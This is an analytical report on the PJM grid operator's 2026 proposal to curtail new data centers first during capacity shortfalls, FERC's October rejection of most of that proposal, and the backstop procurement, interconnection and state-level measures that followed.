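The law on discrimination allows different treatment for customers who are not similarly situated. PJM noted that FERC had recently called large loads a separate category with unusual effects on the grid, and had accepted special rules for them in the Southwest Power Pool. PJM stressed that IRAS was narrow because it would apply only in years with a shortfall, and data centers could avoid it by bringing supply. In return for being curtailed first, data centers could connect without waiting for new power plants.

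PJM said it was singling out these customers because their arrival had caused the shortage, not because they were new or large. It cited a 2023 case in which FERC reasoned that if a power plant's connection creates a need for grid upgrades, the plant may be curtailed before others until the upgrades are finished. This is PJM's best argument for treating new customers differently because it depends on who caused the problem, whereas FERC's findings about the size and behavior of large loads apply just as well to data centers that opened years ago.

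PJM quoted the market monitor's analysis of the December auction as evidence that new large loads were responsible, but the analysis only partly supports that claim. The monitor blamed new data centers and also "the already existing demand from large data centers", which IRAS would not cover.

PJM agreed in advance that FERC could approve the plan with individual parts changed or removed, as long as the result was not an entirely different design. The registry and the basic obligation to bring new capacity could stand alone, but the change to the demand curve depended on the BYONC rules. PJM asked for a decision within 60 days so that data centers could finish negotiating supply contracts, states could prepare their own rules before June 2027, and PJM could redraw the demand curve a month before the December auction.

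## August to October 2026: the objections and FERC's rejection

FERC rejected nearly all of PJM's curtailment plan on October 9, 2026, keeping only the definition of a large load and the registry. According to Troutman Energy Report, FERC rejected the other provisions either because they appeared to be outside its jurisdiction or because PJM had not shown them to be just, reasonable and free of undue discrimination.

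Constellation had already raised both objections to PJM's first version in 2025, and the Data Center Coalition had also accused PJM of exceeding its jurisdiction. State legislators, by contrast, thought the final version did too little.

### The legislators' four demands

On July 31, four days after PJM's board announced its decision, lawmakers from 11 states and the District of Columbia told PJM that the plan would fail to protect their constituents. The PJM Legislators' Collaborative (2026) wanted PJM to meet four demands as a package. PJM's chief executive, Mills (2026), replied on August 10 that PJM's proposals addressed all four, but his answers were narrower than the demands.

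The legislators wanted PJM to remove all large loads from the auction's demand curve immediately and put each one back only when it brought new capacity. Mills answered that, starting with the 2029/2030 auction, PJM would leave out large loads without supply, but only those added since the 2028/2029 forecast. He said that rerunning past auctions would break with precedent. That is a good reason not to reopen the July 2026 result, but it doesn't explain why loads in the older forecast should stay in future auctions.

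The difference could be large. In July 2026 the region had 149,182 MW of unforced capacity (UCAP) against a requirement of 156,013 MW. If the forecast included a hypothetical 10,000 MW of large loads without supply, removing them would cut the requirement to 146,753 MW, at 0.926 MW of requirement per MW of load. Supply would then be 101.7% of the requirement, and the price would fall to just under half the maximum on the demand curve. Under PJM's rule, those loads would stay in the forecast and the price would remain at its maximum until supply caught up. The temporary cap already holds the price well below that maximum, so bills would fall by much less than half.

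The second demand was for PJM to make large loads interruptible before other customers unless they had their own "deliverable" new supply. Mills wrote that PJM's plan would do "precisely" this, but the plan covered only sites that opened after June 1, 2027. It also let a data center rely on a new plant anywhere in the region, even if congested lines sometimes kept that plant's power from reaching the data center.

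The legislators also asked PJM not to make existing customers pay for capacity bought for large loads. Mills replied that PJM would buy the missing capacity through the Reliability Backstop Procurement and that states would have to decide which customers paid. The reply was legally correct, but it gave the legislators no assurance about bills.

Finally, they demanded that PJM respect state policies. Mills had a better answer to this, since PJM would shrink the backstop to account for state programs and had changed the proposal to accommodate a New Jersey law on reducing peak demand.

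### The states' claim to decide

In December 2025, state utility regulators had opposed the market monitor's request to let PJM delay new data centers. Their association, OPSI (2025), told FERC that any order restricting state authority over sales to large customers, or over the facilities that serve them, would violate the Federal Power Act. It also warned of conflicts with rates that states had already approved for large industrial customers.

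A curtailment rule could cause the same kind of conflict. If a state had approved a high minimum bill for a data center's firm service, a federal rule could make that service interruptible while the bill stayed the same. OPSI thought "other mandatory solutions would be more appropriate" than the monitor's.

PJM tried to avoid this problem by ordering cuts by area and leaving states and utilities to carry them out. In its August filing, quoted by Power Magazine, PJM described the plan as creating "an operational reliability resource" that it could call on when a shortage was developing. This wording classed the plan as a federal matter, like the reserves that PJM buys from power plants. But power plants sell reserves voluntarily, whereas a data center would have become part of this resource simply by connecting without new supply.

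In its public fact sheet, PJM also linked early curtailment to the Ratepayer Protection Pledge's promise of "contributing to electric and community resilience". A company could keep that promise in many ways without agreeing to lose power first, so the promise was weak support for a mandatory rule.

### What FERC kept

FERC ruled three days before the date PJM had requested. It treated the parts of the plan differently.

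| Part of the plan | FERC's decision | Who would have had to act |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a large load | Accepted | Nobody |
| Large load registry | Accepted | Load-serving entities |
| Matching new loads with new capacity (BYONC) | Rejected | Load-serving entities, data centers and plant owners |
| Early curtailment (IRAS) | Rejected | Electric distributors and data centers |
| Payment for curtailed load | Rejected | States and electric distributors |
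| Smaller purchases at auction | Rejected | PJM |

FERC could split the plan this way because PJM had agreed in advance to let it. But in 2017 a federal appeals court had ruled, in another case about PJM's capacity market, that FERC may make only minor changes to a section 205 proposal, even if the company that filed it agrees to more. FERC could therefore keep parts that worked independently but could not redesign the curtailment rule.

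In June, FERC (2026) had already indicated that a 50 MW threshold appeared reasonable. It had also suggested narrower limits, which it dropped when it accepted PJM's definition.

The registry took effect on October 12, according to the investment newsletter *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026). It requires suppliers to report information, but no customer loses power because of an entry in it. States can still use the entries to write their own curtailment rules.

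### Why PJM could not choose the customers

FERC noted in its order that the Federal Power Act reserves non-wholesale sales, "most notably any retail sale", for state regulation (quoted in SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers*, 2026). A data center that buys power from its local utility is a retail customer, whatever its size.

That wording closely follows the Supreme Court's opinion in *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association*, the 2016 case that PJM had cited to support its plan. The Court let FERC set payments for demand response because those payments directly affected wholesale prices and the rules governed only wholesale transactions. Customers chose whether to offer reductions, and a state could forbid its customers from taking part.

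PJM's plan would have met the first of those conditions, since curtailing thousands of megawatts affects wholesale prices and reserves. It fit the others badly, because data centers would not have volunteered and a state could not have kept its data centers out of the program altogether.

FERC objected that several provisions "appear to place obligations directly on eligible new large loads", most of which are retail customers. It also objected, in a passage Gayed quotes, that the plan would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed". In an ordinary emergency the utility chooses which customers to curtail, but the proposed tariff would have limited that choice to new large loads without enough supply.

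PJM's assurance that states could apply their own definition of a large load did not change the tariff's wording, which matches FERC's description.

The duty to bring new capacity was a closer case. According to the American Public Power Association, PJM placed that duty on utilities and other load-serving entities, which have to follow PJM's tariff. But if one of them brought no capacity, the only penalty would fall on its retail customer, who would lose priority in a shortage.

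PJM had also argued that national reliability standards require utilities to obey its operating instructions. They do, but the section of the act that lets FERC enforce those standards does not authorize it to set standards for the adequacy of electric service. PJM can use an operating instruction to keep the grid stable on a particular evening, but it would be harder to justify using the same power to give a class of customers less reliable service for years.

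### Why PJM did not prove its case on discrimination

Even where FERC has jurisdiction, PJM had to pass the second test. To establish that its plan was just and reasonable, PJM had to show that the plan was within a reasonable range and that the evidence supported it, but not that it was the best available. To answer the charge of undue discrimination, it had to point to a relevant difference between the customers it treated differently.

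FERC concluded that the plan might be discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). PJM defended the plan by arguing that new large loads had caused the shortage. The cutoff date fits that argument poorly. A data center that opened on May 31, 2027 would add as much to that summer's shortage as an identical one that opened on June 2, but PJM could curtail only the second one early.

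The exemption for data centers matched with new plants from the last two auctions created a similar difficulty, because PJM had already counted those plants. Two new data centers could add equally to a shortage, and one would be exempt because of its contract. PJM's reason for the exemption, fairness to the plants' owners, is unrelated to how much either data center added to the shortage.

A rule based on cause could probably pass FERC review if its exemptions followed the same principle. FERC had accepted special treatment for large loads in the Southwest Power Pool, so it does not require grid operators to treat a data center exactly like a factory or a town.

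The burden of proof also mattered, because in both cases it fell on the party seeking a change. The market monitor failed to prove in March 2026 that PJM's existing rules were unlawful, and PJM failed to prove in October that its new rules were lawful. The two decisions are consistent, and in neither did FERC endorse the present arrangement, in which PJM must plan for data centers that arrive before enough new capacity does.

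### The payment and the smaller auction purchases

The rejection also removed the payment for curtailed data centers, because there was no longer a curtailment service to pay for. The payment might have been hard to defend even on its own. The Supreme Court's 2016 decision covered payments made through the wholesale market, but PJM had left states to decide whether to pay a data center and which local customers would cover the cost, which looks more like a credit on a retail bill. The order did not affect payments for ordinary demand response, which has its own rules.

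PJM's plan to stop buying capacity for most future large loads without supply failed for a different reason. It relied on the BYONC rules to identify which loads had supply, so it could not take effect without them. The plan itself concerned a wholesale matter, how much capacity PJM buys, and FERC already regulates the demand curve.

This was probably the most expensive part of the decision for other customers, though they would start paying for it only once supply began to recover and the auction price could otherwise have fallen. Gayed put owners of existing power plants first among the order's winners, which makes sense because they receive the auction price.

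The order also invalidated two of the answers Mills had given the legislators in August, because PJM could no longer promise to leave future large loads out of the auction or to curtail them before other customers. His remaining answers relied mainly on the backstop, which FERC had accepted but suspended ten days earlier.

### What PJM could still file

Commissioner David Rosner wrote a separate concurring statement. He had also written separately in June, when FERC approved PJM's faster connection process for new power plants. Data Center Frontier reports that he stressed then how much still depended on states, load-serving entities and developers, who have to finance, permit and build the plants.

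The order does not stop PJM from filing again. The jurisdictional objection is mainly about who chooses the customers, so a state could still order its utilities to cut new data centers first. The discrimination finding is closer to an objection to the idea itself, because any rule that cuts new customers first has to justify treating them differently. FERC found that PJM had not justified the difference, but it did not find that doing so was impossible.

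PJM could try to answer the first objection by giving each area a number of megawatts to cut and leaving the choice of customers entirely to the states, but that might leave households worse off. Suppose PJM tells a utility to cut 280 MW before PJM calls on paid demand response, and the state has no rule about data centers. The utility might have to rotate outages among homes at a stage when, under today's rules, PJM would still be paying volunteers to use less. PJM could not safely use such a system until each state had a working rule.

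A second approach would be to offer less reliable transmission service to data centers that ask for it. FERC has clear authority over interstate transmission, and in October 2025 the energy secretary directed it to consider further action on connecting large loads to the transmission system. The Southwest Power Pool already offers such a service, and PJM was developing one. Because data centers would choose the service themselves, this approach would avoid much of the objection about imposing obligations on retail customers. But PJM gave up relying on volunteers because it feared there would be too few, and the order does not make volunteering more attractive.

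PJM could also refile the change to its demand curve separately, but it would need another way to decide which loads had brought enough supply. The registry would provide some of the information. The change would protect other customers from part of the cost of new data centers, though it would not determine who loses power in a shortage.

State rules could in principle do most of what PJM wanted, but they would be hard to coordinate. Before the order, Data Center Frontier had warned that the region could end up with a patchwork of state policies. Developers could then build wherever the rules were weakest and still draw on the same regional supply, which is why New Jersey prefers a regional rule.

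The order eliminated PJM's stricter version, so states that want ready-made rules may well adopt the milder ones that Virginia's regulator and the Data Center Coalition plan to draft as a model.

### Reactions to the order

Gayed thought that FERC was right on both the law and the economics, and that PJM had correctly diagnosed the shortage but chosen the wrong remedy. In his headline, FERC tells PJM that it cannot curtail its way out of a shortage. That goes further than the order, which by his own account rested on narrow legal grounds. PJM also had not claimed that curtailment would end the shortage, and it was trying to buy new capacity through the backstop.

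His better evidence is a deal that Google and Constellation announced on October 6. Google agreed to buy the output of 890 MW of new nuclear capacity for 20 years. Constellation will add that capacity by upgrading 11 reactors in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, for more than $4.3 billion. Gayed calculates that capacity payments at the $325 cap would take about 41 years to cover that investment. He thinks private contracts can pay for new supply that the auction can't pay for, without anyone ordering data centers to provide it.

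The calculation leaves out the energy the reactors will sell, which provides most of their revenue. Still, only 525 MW of new plants and upgrades across the whole region sold capacity in the July auction, so a single contract for 890 MW is significant.

The deal is weaker evidence that rules are unnecessary. Google had signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, and PJM's plan was still before FERC when the companies announced the deal. Under that plan, the upgrades could have exempted Google's data centers from early curtailment, so the prospect of a rule may have made the deal more attractive. The first upgrade is due by 2028 and the last by the end of 2032. All the upgrades together equal only about an eighth of the 6,831 MW shortfall.

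Google also agreed to buy the output of another 2,700 MW from Constellation's existing plants for 15 years. PJM's rules would have given no credit for that part of the deal, because those plants already serve the region. If Google uses their power for new data centers, other customers will need replacement power. Without BYONC, PJM has no rule that distinguishes contracts for new capacity from contracts with existing plants when it decides who should lose power first.

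In *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, Howland (2026) reported on November 19 that state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor wanted PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast. They argued that holding the auction on schedule would threaten reliability and could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

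## October to December 2026: what followed the rejection

When the 2027/2028 delivery year begins on June 1, 2027, PJM will have about 6,500 MW less capacity than its reliability target requires. It will also have no rule for cutting power to new data centers first, because FERC rejected that rule on October 9 and none of PJM's later filings would replace it by June. If supply runs short that summer, PJM will have only its existing emergency procedures to protect ordinary customers.

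PJM has asked FERC to approve three other measures. Two of them could bring more supply, but not by 2027.

| Measure | Planned start | Earliest help in a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability Backstop Procurement | Offers from March 1, 2027 | When the new plants open, which may be as late as June 2032 |
| Joint studies of power plants and large loads | Late 2027 | After the first projects finish the process in 2029 and get built |
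| Rules against sudden disconnection | January 16, 2027, with a year's grace for existing sites | None, because the rules address a different problem |

### What is left for June 2027

Under its emergency manual, PJM still relies first on demand response to protect households. If that is not enough and the Department of Energy has issued an order, PJM can ask data centers to switch to their backup generators. It can then lower the voltage on local lines before it cuts anyone off.

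Suppose customers want 160,000 MW on a hot evening and PJM is 10,000 MW short. The table uses the midpoint of PJM's estimate of demand response in July 2026, the data center load that switched to backup generators on July 22, and the 0.7% reduction PJM got by lowering voltage in recent tests.

| Step | Reduction | Shortage remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Paid demand response | 5,500 MW | 4,500 MW |
| Data centers' backup generators | 3,900 MW | 600 MW |
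| Lower voltage | 1,100 MW | None |

In this example, the backup generators are the only reason nobody loses power involuntarily. Without the federal order, utilities would have to cut off customers using about 3,400 MW, or 2% of demand. The example may also be too optimistic, since some of those data centers could already be signed up for demand response.

The rejected plan would have made little difference that summer, because it covered only data centers that opened after June 1. Its absence will matter more in later years, as more of these data centers connect to the grid.

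Shortages can also occur outside the summer. From October 12 to 14, 2026, temperatures up to 20 degrees above normal led PJM to use emergency procedures at a time of year when owners take plants and power lines out of service for maintenance. A week later, Christopher Pilong, who directs operations planning at PJM, told a FERC conference that this would not have happened two or three years earlier (PJM, 2026). Data centers use almost as much power in October as in July, and Pilong compared their demand to "a rising sea level". If PJM has to call on demand response in more seasons, the customers who provide it may quit, a risk PJM's board described in January.

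Pilong also asked for a framework in which decisions to connect large loads reflect the time needed to build enough generation and transmission. That sounds close to the market monitor's view that data centers should wait for supply, which PJM's board had refused to adopt. But he stated it as a general principle, and PJM has not announced a rule requiring data centers to wait.

### Buying the missing capacity

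PJM's most direct attempt to add supply is the Reliability Backstop Procurement, a one-off purchase that it proposed to FERC on July 31. PJM (2026) set the initial target at 6,831 MW of unforced capacity (UCAP), the amount by which the July auction fell short of the full reliability requirement.

That target covers only the 2028/2029 delivery year. PJM expects data center demand to grow by as much as 70,000 MW by 2038 (Howland, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*, 2026), and the capacity shortfall could reach 50,000 to 60,000 MW within a decade. Buying the full 6,831 MW would fill about an eighth of that shortfall.

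The original design, set out in PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), allowed only new power plants, new demand response and new small local resources to take part. PJM would offer them contracts of up to 15 years and pay an average of no more than $555 per megawatt-day. Because the limit is an average, PJM could buy 100 MW at $700 if it also bought 400 MW at $500. It would rank offers by how early the resources could deliver and by their average cost over the life of the contract.

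The limit is almost exactly the price the July auction would have set across most of the region without its cap. Existing plants get $325 under the cap, so new plants could earn about 70% more. Ohio's industrial customers had proposed a similar split between new and existing plants in their version of Path A. PJM would try it once, for a small part of its supply.

The new plants would have to open by June 1, 2032, though PJM bought them to fill a shortfall in the delivery year starting four years earlier. Owners of late plants could owe penalties for up to three delivery years, unless unfinished grid work was the only cause of the delay.

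Alongside the purchase, PJM is introducing data center companies to developers of new plants so they can sign contracts directly. It asked for proposals on June 9 and planned to continue the matching rounds for six to nine months. Each qualifying contract reduces the amount PJM buys, so customers don't pay twice for the same capacity. Plants that find no private buyer can still offer their capacity to PJM.

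PJM had planned to take offers from September 30. On September 29, FERC accepted much of the proposal but suspended it for five months. According to *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (Howland, 2026), FERC's main concern was how PJM would divide the cost. Two smaller matters were also unsettled: how much collateral load-serving entities had to post, and what a supplier would owe if it left PJM.

PJM filed a revised version on October 29. It now plans to open the offer window on March 1, 2027, when the suspension ends, and close it on March 28 (PJM 2026). It would set the final target a month later and publish the results on May 10, three weeks before the start of the delivery year that is already short of capacity.

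### Who would pay

PJM would charge the cost of the backstop to load-serving entities, which serve both data centers and households. Under the revised plan, each zone's share would depend on how much its large loads are forecast to grow from the 2026 summer peak to 2028/2029. Electric distributors would have to report the growth they consider firm.

Suppose PJM buys 2,000 MW at $555 per megawatt-day, or $405 million a year. Large loads are expected to grow by 6,000 MW across the region, including 1,500 MW in one zone. That zone's suppliers would owe a quarter of the cost, or about $101 million a year. If they charged only the new large loads, a 200 MW data center would pay $13.5 million a year. If they spread the cost equally over 2 million customers, each would pay about $51 a year.

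States would decide which of these happens. When PJM filed the first version, it acknowledged that the plan's success depended on states protecting their customers from these costs. In its October 8 statement, *Energy Department Supports FERC's Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026), the Department of Energy urged PJM to make large new users pay for the generation and infrastructure they need. The closest PJM's plan would come to this is charging the areas where those users are growing.

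Inaccurate forecasts are another risk. If a zone expects 1,500 MW of growth and a developer then cancels a 500 MW project, the zone could still owe up to 15 years of payments for capacity bought partly because of that forecast. Maryland's consumer advocate warned that the original version could leave customers with as much as $562 million in long-term costs (Azhar 2026, *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*).

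The revision protects the remaining customers in other ways. A supplier that leaves PJM would keep paying its share until the contracts end, which matters now that a large utility has threatened to leave. PJM also dropped an exemption for certain municipal utilities and cooperatives. Areas with state programs to reduce peak demand could still opt out but would need a plan lasting at least five years.

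PJM also lowered the collateral it wanted from suppliers. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that the consultancy ICF thinks the revised plan reduces the risks for utilities.

### A smaller target and a disputed auction

In the same article, analysts at Jefferies estimated that PJM might buy as little as 630 MW, because utilities had lowered their forecasts of large loads. At the maximum price, that would cost $128 million a year, compared with about $1.4 billion for the original target.

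If the whole reduction comes from lower forecasts, utilities have removed roughly 6,700 MW of expected load in a few months. Such forecasts had been rising just as abruptly. FERC noted in its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) that the utility serving the Chicago area had raised its estimate of additional large load to 11,000 MW by 2040, 6,000 MW more than it had estimated a year earlier.

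The lower numbers may be more realistic, but utilities also have a new reason to report growth cautiously, because a zone that reports more growth pays more under the revised backstop. If they underreport growth, PJM will buy too little, and the resulting shortage will affect customers across the region.

PJM will recalculate the backstop target with the new numbers, but it had already fixed the terms of its next regular auction, for 2029/2030, scheduled for December 9. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, wrote to PJM in August asking it to prevent excessive prices (*Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030*, 2026). The office noted that PJM was introducing stricter checks on large loads for its 2027 forecast, which it usually finishes in February, and that data centers were having more trouble getting local approval.

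The market monitor called for a postponement on November 12. It calculated that existing and expected data centers had so far added $29.4 billion to the cost of capacity, according to a Utility Dive report quoted in Isabel Miller's *PJM plan would cut grid connection study time in half* (2026). On November 18, consumer advocates from Maryland, Delaware, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Ohio asked PJM for a delay. PJM's board refused, and the advocates then took the request to FERC, less than two weeks before the auction.

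The advocates want a separate auction for data center demand, so that the companies building data centers pay for the capacity they need. Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026) reports their warning that FERC may be unable to undo the results. They also point out that PJM would still have two and a half years before the delivery year begins. PJM's lawyers replied that an emergency case was the wrong place for such a sweeping change. Paula Conboy, who chairs the board, argued that the price cap already protects customers and that removing data center demand could lead PJM to buy less capacity.

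The July results give a rough idea of how much removing load would save customers. If PJM had lowered its requirement then by the 6,200 MW that Jefferies' estimate implies, and sellers had made the same offers, the uncapped price would have been about $490 per megawatt-day, but the capped price would still have been $325. PJM would have had to remove roughly 9,000 MW of load before customers saved anything.

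Correcting the forecasts might therefore do little to lower bills while the cap lasts, whereas removing all data centers, as the advocates want, could lower them considerably. Conboy's concern about reliability matters less during a deep shortage, because PJM then buys nearly everything offered. It would matter more once the price fell below the cap and some plants failed to sell.

### Connecting data centers and power plants together

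FERC had opened a separate case on June 18 about how large loads connect to the transmission system. In a show-cause order to PJM, one of six orders to grid operators, FERC found that PJM's tariff appeared to be unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory. It told PJM and its transmission owners to either defend the tariff or explain how they would fix it.

FERC wanted answers on four subjects:

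- how utilities and suppliers apply for transmission service for a large load, and how PJM studies the request
- what the necessary grid upgrades cost, and how to keep that cost from shifting to other customers
- what services PJM could offer to large loads that are willing to limit their use of the grid
- what terms should apply to power plants that serve a large load nearby or on the same site

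FERC also gave PJM 30 days to report how it would ensure enough generation for existing and new large loads. It did not order PJM to require data centers to supply any of that generation.

FERC suggested a standard agreement between PJM, the transmission owner and whoever takes service for the large load. According to the law firm White & Case, the data center would have to contribute a minimum amount toward the transmission owner's costs, backed by financial guarantees. If a utility built a line for 500 MW and the data center used only 200 MW, other customers would have some protection from paying for the rest. Consumer advocates from five states objected that FERC had failed to address how PJM divides the cost of upgrades among customers, as Howland reported in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026).

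PJM answered on November 16 with a 1,067-page proposal called Fast Energization. Under the proposal, PJM would study new power plants, transmission upgrades and large loads together, in one year instead of two. It would also require money and proof of readiness earlier, to discourage speculative projects, and would show states which grid improvements each large load requires so that states could bill the load for them (PJM 2026).

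PJM announced the plan just after its own bring-your-own-capacity rule was rejected. In the announcement, PJM did not mention any duty to bring new supply or any order of curtailment in a capacity shortage. Other grid operators filed proposals the same day, and some included bring-your-own-capacity rules, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*.

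Fast Energization would create new transmission services for data centers that can limit their use of the grid, including an interim service while utilities finish upgrades. Suppose a 200 MW data center connects where the lines can deliver only 150 MW on the hottest days. Under the interim service, it could open immediately if it stayed below 150 MW on those days until the utility strengthened the lines.

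That deals with a shortage of transmission. On an evening when the lines have spare capacity but the region has too few power plants running, the same data center could add its full 200 MW to the shortage. A non-firm service could help with both kinds of shortage if its terms allowed PJM to cut the customer whenever reserves were low. In August, PJM had planned to cut non-firm customers just before it used IRAS. The service would be voluntary, so it avoids much of FERC's October objection, but it would protect households only if enough data centers chose it.

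Pilong told FERC that PJM needs data centers to follow operating instructions as reliably as power plants do. PJM and Emerald AI are exploring how data centers could reduce or postpone some computing. Studies are planned or under way at several sites, including an Nvidia facility in Manassas, Virginia. These trials may show how much non-firm service data centers could accept, but a successful trial would not oblige any data center to sign up for it.

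The Data Center Coalition warned PJM's board in October that Fast Energization's combined studies could delay both power plants and data centers. John Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, made a similar argument for the Corporate Energy Buyers Association. The worry is plausible because a power plant that withdraws from a combined study could delay data centers as well as other plants. PJM's earlier deposits should reduce withdrawals, but nobody will know by how much until the first round.

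PJM asked for a FERC decision within 120 days, by mid-March. The new process would not start until late 2027, and the first projects would finish it in 2029, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM Fast Energization* (2026). Developers would then still have to build the plants.

### When data centers disconnect without warning

On July 22, data centers drawing nearly 3,900 MW switched to their own generators even though PJM had enough power for them. In a planned curtailment, by contrast, PJM needs less demand and tells data centers how much to cut and when.

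Data centers switch over to protect their equipment from changes in voltage, which is sensible for a single site. But supply and demand on a grid have to match at every moment, so when thousands of megawatts of demand disappear, power plants are producing too much. Voltage and frequency can rise, and if power plants disconnect to avoid damage, the grid can go from too much power to too little. PJM kept control on July 22, but the event affected the whole Eastern Interconnection, the grid that serves most of the eastern half of North America.

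PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of large computing sites, according to PJM Inside Lines, so the load that switched over equaled almost 40% of that. PJM forecasts up to 30,000 MW more by 2030. If the total reached 40,000 MW and the same share disconnected at once, PJM would lose about 15,600 MW of demand.

On November 16, PJM proposed ride-through rules, which would require data centers to stay connected during voltage and frequency disturbances within set limits. The rules would apply to computing sites of 50 MW or more. New sites would have to show that they comply before they could connect and operate. Existing sites would have until January 16, 2028, or a year after they begin operating, whichever is later. PJM says the July 22 event would have been less severe if data centers had followed these rules.

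Unlike the curtailment plan, the proposal covers old and new sites, so PJM does not have to explain why two identical data centers should have different duties. It still puts obligations directly on data centers, which was one of FERC's objections in October. PJM has a stronger case this time because the rules concern grid stability rather than rationing a shortage. FERC is also moving in the same direction, having set deadlines for national data center reliability standards at its July meeting, as Howland (2026) reported in *PJM capacity auction results compound ‘alarm bells’*.

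The rules could make an orderly curtailment safer because PJM also wants to limit how quickly data centers increase or reduce their demand, but they would not give PJM more electricity in a shortage. Data centers can cause an emergency by disconnecting on their own, but they can help during one if they leave the grid gradually when asked.

### What falls to the states

States can still decide which retail customers lose power first. A state could order its utilities to put data centers without new supply first in their manual load dump plans, which would avoid the main jurisdictional problem in the October order.

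But a load dump comes very late in an emergency and leaves utilities only five minutes to act. A state that wanted data centers to switch to backup generators earlier would need to give them time to prepare and a reliable way to receive instructions.

New Jersey has gone further with its 2026 law, but one state's law cannot prevent a regional shortage.

Virginia's regulator and the Data Center Coalition plan to finish their model rules in February 2027. A state that wanted to use them in the first short delivery year would then have less than four months to adopt them, identify the customers and test the arrangements.

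States have more immediate control over costs. They can create a separate rate for data centers, assign them the backstop charges and require them to pay for grid upgrades even if they use less power than expected. Fast Energization would give regulators better information for these decisions. All of this could reduce what households pay for capacity and power lines that data centers need, but it would not prevent a blackout in June 2027.

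### The market redesign

PJM had not chosen among the white paper's three paths by mid-September, and its fall filings do not settle the choice. Faster connections and new plants would help under any path, and the backstop is a one-time purchase rather than a permanent market for long-term contracts.

PJM still has to choose an approach for 2030/2031, and the auction for that year is due in May 2027. The temporary price cap does not cover that auction, so unless PJM extends the cap again or adopts a new market design, customers would face much higher prices if the shortage continued.

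The October order made it harder for PJM to start the pilot of Path B in 2027, as planned in the white paper, because IRAS would have been the obvious way to run it. PJM could now try a voluntary version through non-firm transmission service, but only if FERC approves it and data centers sign up.

The backstop could help test Path A's premise that developers need long-term contracts. If many of them offer new plants below $555 per megawatt-day in March, that would support the premise. If few do, turbines, permits and grid connections are probably the larger obstacles. But a target of only 630 MW would be a weak test, since a single large gas plant could fill it.
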